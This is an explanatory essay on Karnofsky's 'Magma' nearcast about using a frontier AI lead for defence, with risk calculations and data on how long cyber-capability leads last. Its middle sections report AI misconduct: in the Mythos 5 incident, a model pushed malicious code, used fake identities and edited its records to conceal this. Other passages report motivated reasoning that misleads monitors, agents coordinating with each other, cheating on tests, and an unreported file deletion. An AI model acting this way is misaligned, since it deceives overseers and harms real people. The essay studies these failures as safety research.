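# Defensive and demonstrative uses of a frontier AI lead

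## The position of a cautious AI developer in the lead

Some writers on AI strategy propose that a safety-minded company that builds very powerful AI before its rivals should use its temporary lead to protect the world from less careful developers. Its systems could find and repair weaknesses in software, watch for dangerous AI elsewhere, produce public evidence of danger, and help build common standards and monitoring. These defensive and demonstrative uses differ from a pivotal act, in which one actor uses its AI to stop all rival projects.

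Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and has worked full-time at the AI company Anthropic since January 2025, analyzed the leader's position in a series of essays in 2022. In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagined a leading AI company called Magma, a name he took from Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most research. It also has a lead of between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy equally capable AI.

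Magma's lead could come from better funding, algorithms or staff, or from rivals who are about as cautious as Magma and so do not rush. The scenario can last longer than the lead of six months to two years, because Magma spends much of it trying to stay ahead.

Karnofsky calls this kind of exercise a nearcast, an analysis that assumes transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. The idea is modeled on the election "nowcast", which projects who would win if the vote were held today. He argued that early arrival is worth thinking through in advance because it would leave the least time to think, and that strategists might learn something by repeating the exercise as the world changes. He also expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. He acknowledged that if the world is still ordinary when transformative AI is a year off, the change will be very abrupt, and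 he thought the real transition would be somewhat slower. He kept the abrupt version because a single large decision to deploy or hold back is easier to reason about than one of many product releases, each slightly riskier than the last.

### Action risk and inaction risk

Magma trains its AI by rewarding behaviour that human judges approve of, across many kinds of task. Following Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that this method produces misaligned AI by default, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. He also assumed that this misalignment is hard to detect. Penalising a system whenever it misbehaves may teach it to behave well or to wait until misbehaviour would succeed, and Magma would observe the same good conduct in both cases.

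Magma therefore has to balance two risks. Action risk is the risk that Magma's own AI causes a catastrophe. Karnofsky thought that free access to the internet might be enough for a sufficiently capable system to cause one. The system could exploit security holes, copy itself until its numbers rivalled the human population, and manipulate people into helping it. Inaction risk is the risk that a less careful developer causes a catastrophe while Magma holds back.

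Refusing to build removes action risk but not inaction risk, since by assumption another developer will build comparable AI within about two years. A developer that continues where Magma stopped is probably less careful than Magma. Refusal may even make matters worse, because Magma would have to face the other developer's AI without comparable AI of its own.

The argument depends on how rivals would respond if the careful company withdrew. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky rejected the common view that every developer in the AI race would like to slow down. He said that too many of them doubt the risks, or perhaps do not care about them, and that if Anthropic dropped out they would welcome the better odds and easier recruiting. He expected that if everyone who considers AI very dangerous left the field, progress would slow only slightly. Other things equal,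 he would prefer slower progress, but he thought their departure would do more harm than good.

Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, as he told Wiblin, because he works at Anthropic and is married to its president and co-founder. His claim is also a forecast about competitors' motives, and nobody has tested it by leaving the frontier. Critics of Anthropic hold that its presence there feeds the race and offsets much or all of the good its safety research does. Karnofsky's own *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* describes support for "successful-but-careful AI projects" as highly controversial. If the critics are right, a cautious company adds to inaction risk by working its way into Magma's position. Their objection applies more strongly to the years spent building a lead than to a company that already has one, as Magma does when the nearcast begins.

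Anthropic has since written the argument into its safety policy. In February 2026, it dropped the policy's earlier commitment to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation.

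The research organisation GovAI noted in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's main justification for the change was a collective action problem. Karnofsky, who led the drafting, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem. The two diagnoses support the same decision not to pause alone, but they call for different remedies. If every developer would slow down provided that the rest did, an agreement that each could verify would deal with inaction risk. Anthropic has adopted commitments meant to keep it in line with stricter industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. But if some developers would not slow down on any terms, an agreement among the rest would not remove the danger, and somebody would have to restrain the unwilling developers or withstand what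 they build. Karnofsky allowed that a company might still one day do best to pause alone to sound the alarm, depending on the evidence and the politics of the moment.

### Containing the incautious

Karnofsky divides companies, governments and anyone else who might build or control powerful AI into the cautious, who take the risk of misalignment very seriously, and the incautious, who do not. He hopes that at any given time the cautious together can restrain or withstand the incautious, which he calls containment. This could mean stopping the incautious from deploying misaligned AI, or stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe after its release. He compares the situation to a race through a minefield where a single mine could endanger every runner. The cautious must move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough to avoid setting off a mine themselves.

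Containment therefore requires cautious developers to have powerful AI. Karnofsky wrote that Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind its safety effort, must be at least as powerful as the combined less safe systems that others might deploy. Magma must keep meeting this requirement because everyone's AI keeps improving. While good defences hold, Magma builds a more capable system that is still safe, and the cycle repeats, perhaps many times.

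The cycle can break if safety methods that worked on one generation of AI fail on the next, or if incautious developers outspend cautious ones. The problem is harder if attack is much easier than defence, because safe systems might then have several times the resources of dangerous ones and still fail to prevent catastrophic damage. Karnofsky was fairly hopeful about this in the interview with Wiblin, arguing that historically the side with 90% of the resources usually wins. That argument is reasonable for wars and commercial competition, where strength accumulates, but weaker for threats such as engineered pathogens, where one success by the smaller side could be enough.

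Karnofsky also did not settle how to determine which actors count as cautious. Even a cautious company may not end up with the safest system, because safety depends partly on luck. Its chosen safety method may turn out badly, while a less careful rival ends up with a safer system. If that happened to Magma, it would do better to let the rival's AI do the protective work. The two companies would find this easier to agree on before either knew whose system was safer.

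### The three phases

The scenario also includes IAIA, a hypothetical International AI Agency that tracks transformative AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private non-profit to a treaty-backed agency. Karnofsky follows Magma and IAIA through three phases, whose boundaries he expected to be fuzzy.

Phase 1 is the time before anyone has AI that is both transformative and reliably safe. Magma's main task is to make its own systems safe. It also tightens its security, both to stop thieves from copying the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and to contain its own unfinished AI, which might try to escape. It seeks deals with competitors, such as sharing information, holding shares in one another or merging, so that each has less reason to hurry. Karnofsky thought such deals would become easier once it was clear who was ahead; his impression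 in 2022 was that companies disagreed radically about which of them would matter. Magma also shares some of what it learns, such as demonstrations of AI deceiving its supervisors and methods for correcting the fault, but withholds what would mainly help others build faster.

IAIA tries to find out how close each major project is to dangerous capability and what safety testing it does. It can put pressure on a careless company by criticising it in public, or by endorsing its better-behaved competitors, which would help them recruit and perhaps get computing power. If it has enough standing, it can recommend that governments penalise a project or shut it down.

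Phase 2 begins when Magma has AI that is both transformative and reliably safe, while other developers could still release something disastrous. Karnofsky avoids saying that Magma has by then "solved" alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its developers intend. Magma has grounds for trusting particular systems in particular uses, but it will have to reassess each more capable successor. It now uses AI that it judges safe to reduce the danger from other developers' AI, which Karnofsky calls defensive deployment. It offers products that find and patch security holes, searches the data available to it for signs of misaligned AI at work, and keeps making its systems more capable so that the safe ones stay ahead.

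IAIA can ask for more in this phase because better tools are available. It might require any system above a certain capability to do as well on alignment tests as it would if built with the best known methods. It might also arrange for trusted AI systems to monitor certain settings for misaligned AI, and limit sales of Magma's products to states that accept its inspections. If even this looks insufficient, Karnofsky has both organisations ask governments to take drastic measures against dangerous projects.

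In phase 3, the danger of misaligned AI has fallen very low everywhere, and the main danger is that individuals or governments could use perfectly obedient AI to seize power. If several of them make credible bids for lasting global dominance, Magma might support a coalition it considers beneficial, while IAIA tries to broker a compromise that the parties can enforce. If instead the world still consists of governments that mostly respect one another's borders, Karnofsky would want AI developers to work on making people more capable and more inclined to care about the good of all.

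The whole plan depends on the step from phase 1 to phase 2, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a company may struggle to tell whether it has crossed such a line. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, as Karnofsky reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would visibly cross. Misalignment is probably harder to establish than what an AI can help people do, because a misaligned AI may have a motive to hide its misalignment, whereas volunteers in a trial have no motive to hide what the AI helped them do.

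### What a trusted system could do

Karnofsky listed five kinds of work for AI that Magma has made powerful and relatively safe:

- Defence, deterrence and hardening. Hardening means removing weaknesses that a hostile AI or its user could exploit, and Magma's systems could find and patch such weaknesses in software. Magma could also give companies and governments tools that watch for dangerous actions. Safe AI in wide use would compete with misaligned AI for money and influence, which lowers the latter's chances and makes a risky release less profitable for an incautious developer.
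- Alignment research. AI could speed up the search for better safety methods. These would reduce action risk at Magma and, once Magma shared them with competitors, inaction risk too.
- Coordination. AI could help to design monitoring that exposes risky behaviour while protecting trade secrets and privacy as far as possible. It could also help to produce evidence and demonstrations of the danger.
- Enforcement. In partnership with a government or an international body, Magma could supply technology for detecting violations of an agreement and stopping them, including military technology. Karnofsky noted that this category "brings many concerns of its own".
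- Advice. AI might come up with better plans for the whole predicament, such as a workable proposal for global governance and convincing arguments for it.

He expected hardening to reduce inaction risk temporarily and give Magma more time to work, whereas some of the other applications could reduce the risk more decisively.

The defensive and demonstrative uses of a lead are hardening, detecting dangerous AI elsewhere, providing public evidence of danger, and helping with standards and monitoring. They come mostly from the entries on defence and coordination. Alignment research and advice inside Magma support all of them. Enforcement overlaps with these uses when it means detecting violations, but it becomes more like a pivotal act the more it relies on force.

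One system could serve several of these purposes. Suppose that Magma has an AI that is very good at finding flaws in software, and has reason to trust it. Magma could use it to make its own model weights harder to steal, and offer it as a product to hospitals and banks so that they can repair their systems before they are attacked. The AI could also search network records for intrusions that exploit the kinds of flaw it knows how to find. Magma could demonstrate it on a test network to show officials what a careless company's equivalent could do to a real one, and an IAIA inspector could use it to check whether a developer's security meets the required standard. All of these uses depend on the same judgement that the system is safe. If Magma is wrong, it has placed a misaligned AI with expert knowledge of software flaws inside hospitals, banks and the IAIA.

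Karnofsky simplified the politics to bring out what might be possible. He assumed that Magma and IAIA are both good actors, meaning that they intend to help humanity and act in ways that actually do, and that each sees the other as a good actor. He acknowledged that real relations could be less trusting. Magma might then limit itself to measures that don't need IAIA's cooperation, and IAIA might come to treat Magma as an adversary. IAIA is also more speculative than Magma. In July 2026, Anthropic, which resembles Magma in several ways, was still recommending that third parties govern all the relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

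Karnofsky's other large simplification concerns the goal. He aimed for safe, widely available advanced technology, with the same governments in charge of the same populations, and left improving those governments to the world as a whole. He hoped that many parties could accept this outcome even if none thought it ideal. His third phase is hard to reconcile with this goal, because a company that helps one coalition dominate world affairs changes the position of existing governments.

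## Deciding when an AI system is safe enough for defensive work

Under Karnofsky's rule for defensive deployment, a developer should deploy a system when holding it back is riskier than deploying it. How safe the system must be therefore depends on the situation. If careless rivals are about to release something worse, it may be worth using a system that would otherwise be too dangerous. Even a fairly safe system may not be worth using if it does little to restrain those rivals.

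Suppose, as an invented example, that other developers' AI has a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe. Deploying Magma's system defensively would cut this to 15%, but the system would add a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.85 × 0.98, or 83.3%, so total risk falls from 20% to 16.7%. If Magma has misjudged its system and the added risk is actually 6%, the chance of avoiding both is 0.85 × 0.94, or 79.9%. Total risk is then 20.1%, slightly higher than without deployment.

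More generally, if deployment lowers the risk posed by others from r to s, it helps only when the system's own risk is below (r − s) / (1 − s), which is about 5.9% in this example. Magma must therefore distinguish a 2% risk from a 6% risk for an event that has never happened. It also has to guess how dangerous its rivals' systems are and how soon they will arrive. Karnofsky expects the cycle of deploying and improving to repeat many times, which makes the calculation harder still. Three successive systems that each add a 2% risk would cancel the benefit, unless the later ones further reduced the risk from others.

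Karnofsky warned that each developer will find it easy to believe that its own systems are safer than everyone else's and that it should go ahead. Several companies could sincerely apply the rule, each counting the others as part of the 20%, and all deploy. The company that deploys first may be the one that underestimated its risk the most.

### Properties that make a system usable

Ideally, Magma's AI would pursue what people would want if they fully understood what it was doing. Karnofsky thought it very unclear how to train for that, and suggested also aiming for properties that might be easier to define:

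- Honesty means giving non-deceptive answers to fairly straightforward questions. An operator could ask an honest system whether its plan would leave people safe and informed, and reject many harmful plans on the strength of the answer.
- Corrigibility means letting people alter the system or shut it down.
- Legibility means that the system works to help people follow its reasoning, so that an engineer who receives a software repair can see why it works.
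- Limited aims are goals too modest to give a system much reason to seize control. Karnofsky hoped that developers could use limited systems to automate safety research before building anything more ambitious.

Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for any of these, since a system may be waiting until misbehaviour would succeed. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned how his daughters would treat him only after giving them his power. Training can also make the problem worse. If nobody notices that an AI has tampered with tests to make its faulty code appear to work, training strengthens its habit of exploiting what supervisors miss.

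The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks testing whether a model will misbehave is a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI lab and reported no confirmed sabotage of safety research. This is mildly reassuring about one kind of misbehaviour in those four models, but it is little evidence about their successors.

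Anthropic had a less reassuring experience that same month with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's safety documentation, Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before letting its staff use it as an agent. The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only during monitored use inside the company. In July, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

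### The Mythos 5 incident

The best-documented failure involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic offers the model by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In its own behaviour tests, Anthropic had found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

In July 2026 AISI gave seven models a security exercise in which an agent had to break into a simulated network to reach a goal, such as a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents going beyond the exercise in 10 of the 122 runs and taking 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then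 created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and the agents had not been told to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, mistaken instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to finish its task. Overstepping for that reason is a milder fault than the hidden ambitions Karnofsky worried about, but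 defensive work also consists of hard security tasks that reward persistence, so the same fault could appear there.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and calls the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic rated the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

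During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined for AISI whether this was an honest mistake. On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another AI simulating the internet's responses, or asked it directly about the target.

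With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs in 25. A plain prohibition worked far better than facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion.

These results count against relying on honesty alone. Karnofsky hoped that operators could screen out bad plans by asking questions, but Mythos 5 could answer correctly and still attack. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in cases where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models,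 including Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 did little better on legibility. It often justified the attack with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers have such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured carrying on, a pattern they called "motivated reasoning". Such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's misconduct because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

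Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, noted the main reason given in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
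| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were roughly level in Anthropic's earlier tests, but their rates here were 60% and 8%. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

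Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to recognise that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Magma would face the same uncertainty about its own system, with higher stakes.

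### Narrow tasks and checkable outputs

If Magma cannot establish that a system is trustworthy, it can give the system work that requires less trust. For example, it could ask the system to find flaws in a copy of a hospital's software. The system needs no internet access for this, and engineers can reproduce each flaw and test each repair before anything goes live. Protecting the hospital's network requires more trust, because the system must decide for itself what counts as a threat and act on live equipment, and months may pass before anyone discovers a bad decision.

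Narrow work may bring a smaller benefit, but that benefit can remain even if the estimate of the system's own risk is further off. Suppose the narrow task cuts the risk from others from 20% to only 18%, and Magma estimates the system's own risk in that role at 0.3%. Total risk is then 18.2%. If the system's true risk is three times the estimate, an error that wiped out the gain in the first example, total risk is still only 18.7%.

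But the checks have to cover how a model got its answer as well as the answer itself. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 security tasks and found that 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, so scoring only the final answers would have greatly overrated the models. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating.

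The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a broader measure of cheating on ordinary tasks. The measure counts cases in which an agent tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

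Cheating rates varied widely across the 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four models with publicly available weights from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but they don't account for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. A model that behaves well in one test may also behave badly in another. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, although it attempted delivery in only 1% of AISI's simulated exercises.

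If real repairs resembled Gray Swan's scenarios, even a system with the best of these rates, 0.8%, would cheat on about 80 of every 10,000 repairs, too many for Magma to skip checking. People could not closely review that many repairs, so Magma would probably use other AI systems as checkers, as Karnofsky suggested. He stressed that developers must make it hard for such systems to coordinate against people. In AISI's July test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

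### How much trust each use needs

Of the four defensive and demonstrative uses, producing public evidence of danger requires the least trust in the AI. The demonstrated AI can be untrusted, because the purpose is to show it misbehaving, and outside researchers can repeat the demonstration. Magma mainly needs to contain the AI securely. It would need to trust the AI more if the AI also wrote the case presented to officials, since a persuasive AI could mislead them.

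Hardening software requires somewhat more confidence in the AI system, because engineers can check every flaw and repair it reports but cannot easily check what it leaves out. A misaligned system could report 99 flaws and keep the hundredth for later use. A separately developed system searching the same code would catch some of these omissions.

An AI system that detects dangerous AI elsewhere is harder to check. It needs continuous access to large amounts of other people's data, and most of the time it will report nothing. Magma can plant known examples and count how many the detector catches, but this tests only how well it recognises dangers somebody has already thought of. A misaligned detector might also deliberately ignore other misaligned AI.

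Using an AI to help with standards and monitoring requires the most trust, at least where people rely on its judgement. People can't quickly test whether a proposed rule is good, and a subtly bad rule could weaken safety checks at every company that adopts it. Rival companies and governments would also have to trust the system, although they did not build it and may suspect its owner's motives.

The order applies to a typical version of each use. An agent that repairs live hospital equipment without review needs more trust than one that drafts a technical standard for a committee of experts.

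### The dangerous valley

Improving a system's safety can make the world less safe for a while. This happens when the system becomes safe enough that its developer is tempted to deploy it, but not safe enough for its deployment to benefit the world.

In the first example, suppose an early version of Magma's system would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if released. It misbehaves so openly that nobody would release it, and total risk remains 20%. Further training removes the visible misbehaviour and lowers the system's own risk to 10%. The system now passes its tests and customers want it, so Magma releases it, and total risk rises to 23.5%. If Magma had kept working until the system's own risk was 2%, releasing it would have cut total risk to 16.7%.

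Karnofsky suggested that the valley could be wide because making AI safe enough to sell may take much less work than making it robustly safe, and a different kind of work. A company can train away the faults that customers see without removing the hidden ones. A defensive purpose may add to the temptation by giving the company a public-spirited reason to do what would also make it money.

Magma cannot tell from test results alone when it has left the valley, since the results may look equally good at 10% and at 2%. It could begin with narrow tasks, where a misjudgement would do less harm, and let people who do not profit from wider deployment decide whether to allow it. Karnofsky wanted AI companies to set up governance in advance that could make such decisions against their commercial interest, because shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable system.

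## How long a lead lasts and how to divide it

Magma can use the time its lead gives it to make its own AI safer, protect everyone else or build more capable AI. Rivals keep catching up while it decides, and the months Magma needs to get out of the dangerous valley also use up part of the lead.

### A simple model

Suppose that Magma is L months ahead, meaning that rivals working at its normal pace would need L months to reach the point where it stands today. To free people and computing power for protective work, Magma gives up a share s of its pace. If s is 0.5 it advances at half speed, and if s is 1 it stops advancing altogether. Theft, imitation and rivals' own acceleration meanwhile take away another k months of lead every month. After t months the remaining lead is L − (s + k)t, so the lead lasts

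T = L / (s + k) months.

The table shows this calculation for a seven-month lead. Its last column gives the protective work Magma completes before the lead runs out, measured in months of the whole company's effort. These figures assume that everything Magma withdraws from building better AI goes into protection.

| Share of pace given up (s) | Erosion (k) | Lead lasts | Protective work completed |
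|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 1 | 0 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |
| 1 | 0.25 | 5.6 months | 5.6 months |

Without erosion, Magma gets seven months of protective work at either speed. With erosion, using the lead slowly wastes much of it. If Magma gave up only a tenth of its pace, the lead would last 20 months but yield two months of protective work. Stopping completely yields the most protective work, but all of it has to fit into 5.6 calendar months, and some of it may not. A hospital might need half a year to test and install a repair, no matter how many engineers Magma assigns to it.

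In this model, better security can add more protective work than it takes to put in place. If Magma gives up half its pace, using better security to cut k from 0.25 to 0.1 extends the lead from 9.3 months to 11.7 and raises protective work from 4.7 months to 5.8. The gain is a little over a month of work, so Magma benefits overall if the security takes less effort than that.

T is the time until a rival catches up with Magma, however far Magma has advanced by then. The more urgent date for anyone trying to protect a hospital is when rivals reach the level at which AI first becomes dangerous. If Magma is at that level today, rivals reach it in L / (1 + k) months, or 5.6 in the example, whether or not Magma keeps advancing. If Magma slowed by only a tenth, it could stay ahead for 20 months, but careless developers would have dangerous AI for the last 14 of them, and Magma would depend on its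 stronger systems to contain theirs during that time.

The model simplifies in several ways. It treats theft as a steady leak, but a thief who copies the weights takes the whole lead at once. If the chance of such a theft were 3% a month (an invented figure), Magma would have an 81% chance of going seven months without one and a 65% chance of going 14. The model also holds everyone's pace constant, although a month may bring far more progress once AI does much of the research. It leaves out how rivals react when they see the leader slow down. Magma also has to guess L, because it can't see inside other companies.

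### How long recent leads have lasted

The clearest evidence concerns hacking, because governments and research groups test it often. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that the company had been most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws in software into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete attack.

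Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos is about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw). It compared the result with the linear trend among earlier models since early 2025. The advance was less clear in finding flaws, which earlier models already did very well.

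Those seven months are a lead over the trend, and a competitor can be ahead of the trend too. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of it. On 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's upgraded GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. That was eleven weeks after Glasswing's members received Mythos Preview and two weeks after Anthropic released the modestly stronger Mythos 5. Such comparisons can mislead when scores are close to the maximum, and some early tests failed to show Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 for this reason. Even so, Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor seems to have lasted about three months.

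Glasswing's members had a different deadline, set by open-weight models. OpenAI can monitor and ban its users, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones as preparation time for defenders. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025.

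*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also places the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, but level with GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall ability. The model's lag therefore depends on what the tester measures, and is four months for hacking and six for overall ability.

Estimates of the lag also depend on the choice of benchmark. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. But *How far behind are open models*, which compares public benchmarks with private ones, found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag could be nearly eight. The private figure may be too high, though, because private testers often run open models through outside hosting services, some of which may run them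 badly.

### What happened after Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released its weights about two weeks later, less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concluded that the two models were similarly strong at building complete attacks. In a test of writing exploits for known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to figures reproduced in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). In a second test, of 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both failed all 100 tasks.

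One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, and Vonk put the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200.

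Epoch AI's measurements suggest a longer lag. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, scored GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking index and found it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That would make it roughly as good as the leading models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 caught up in building exploits but stayed behind in other skills that the index includes. Anthropic also has an interest in the question, because a free model that matches Mythos Preview competes with its products and supports its case for having restricted Mythos Preview. But the exploit tests are probably more relevant to a browser maker, because an attacker who can write a working exploit does not need to match Mythos Preview in other skills.

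Defenders of hackable software should therefore plan on a head start of four to seven months. These lags measure how long followers took to reach a fixed level, so they correspond to L / (1 + k) in the model. They already include the effects of imitation, so shortening them further to account for erosion would count those effects twice.

Dangerous capability may also spread faster than serious attacks do. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports an analysis by the AI commentator Nathan Lambert, according to which no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the release of its weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks suggests that defenders had at least a few more weeks than the capability tests imply. But attackers rarely announce which model they used, and a month is a short time for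 attackers to plan a serious operation and for investigators to trace it.

How Z.ai caught up matters to anyone hoping to make a lead last longer. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that the company attributes all the improvement to further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that Z.ai let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments, which a competitor can do without stealing anything.

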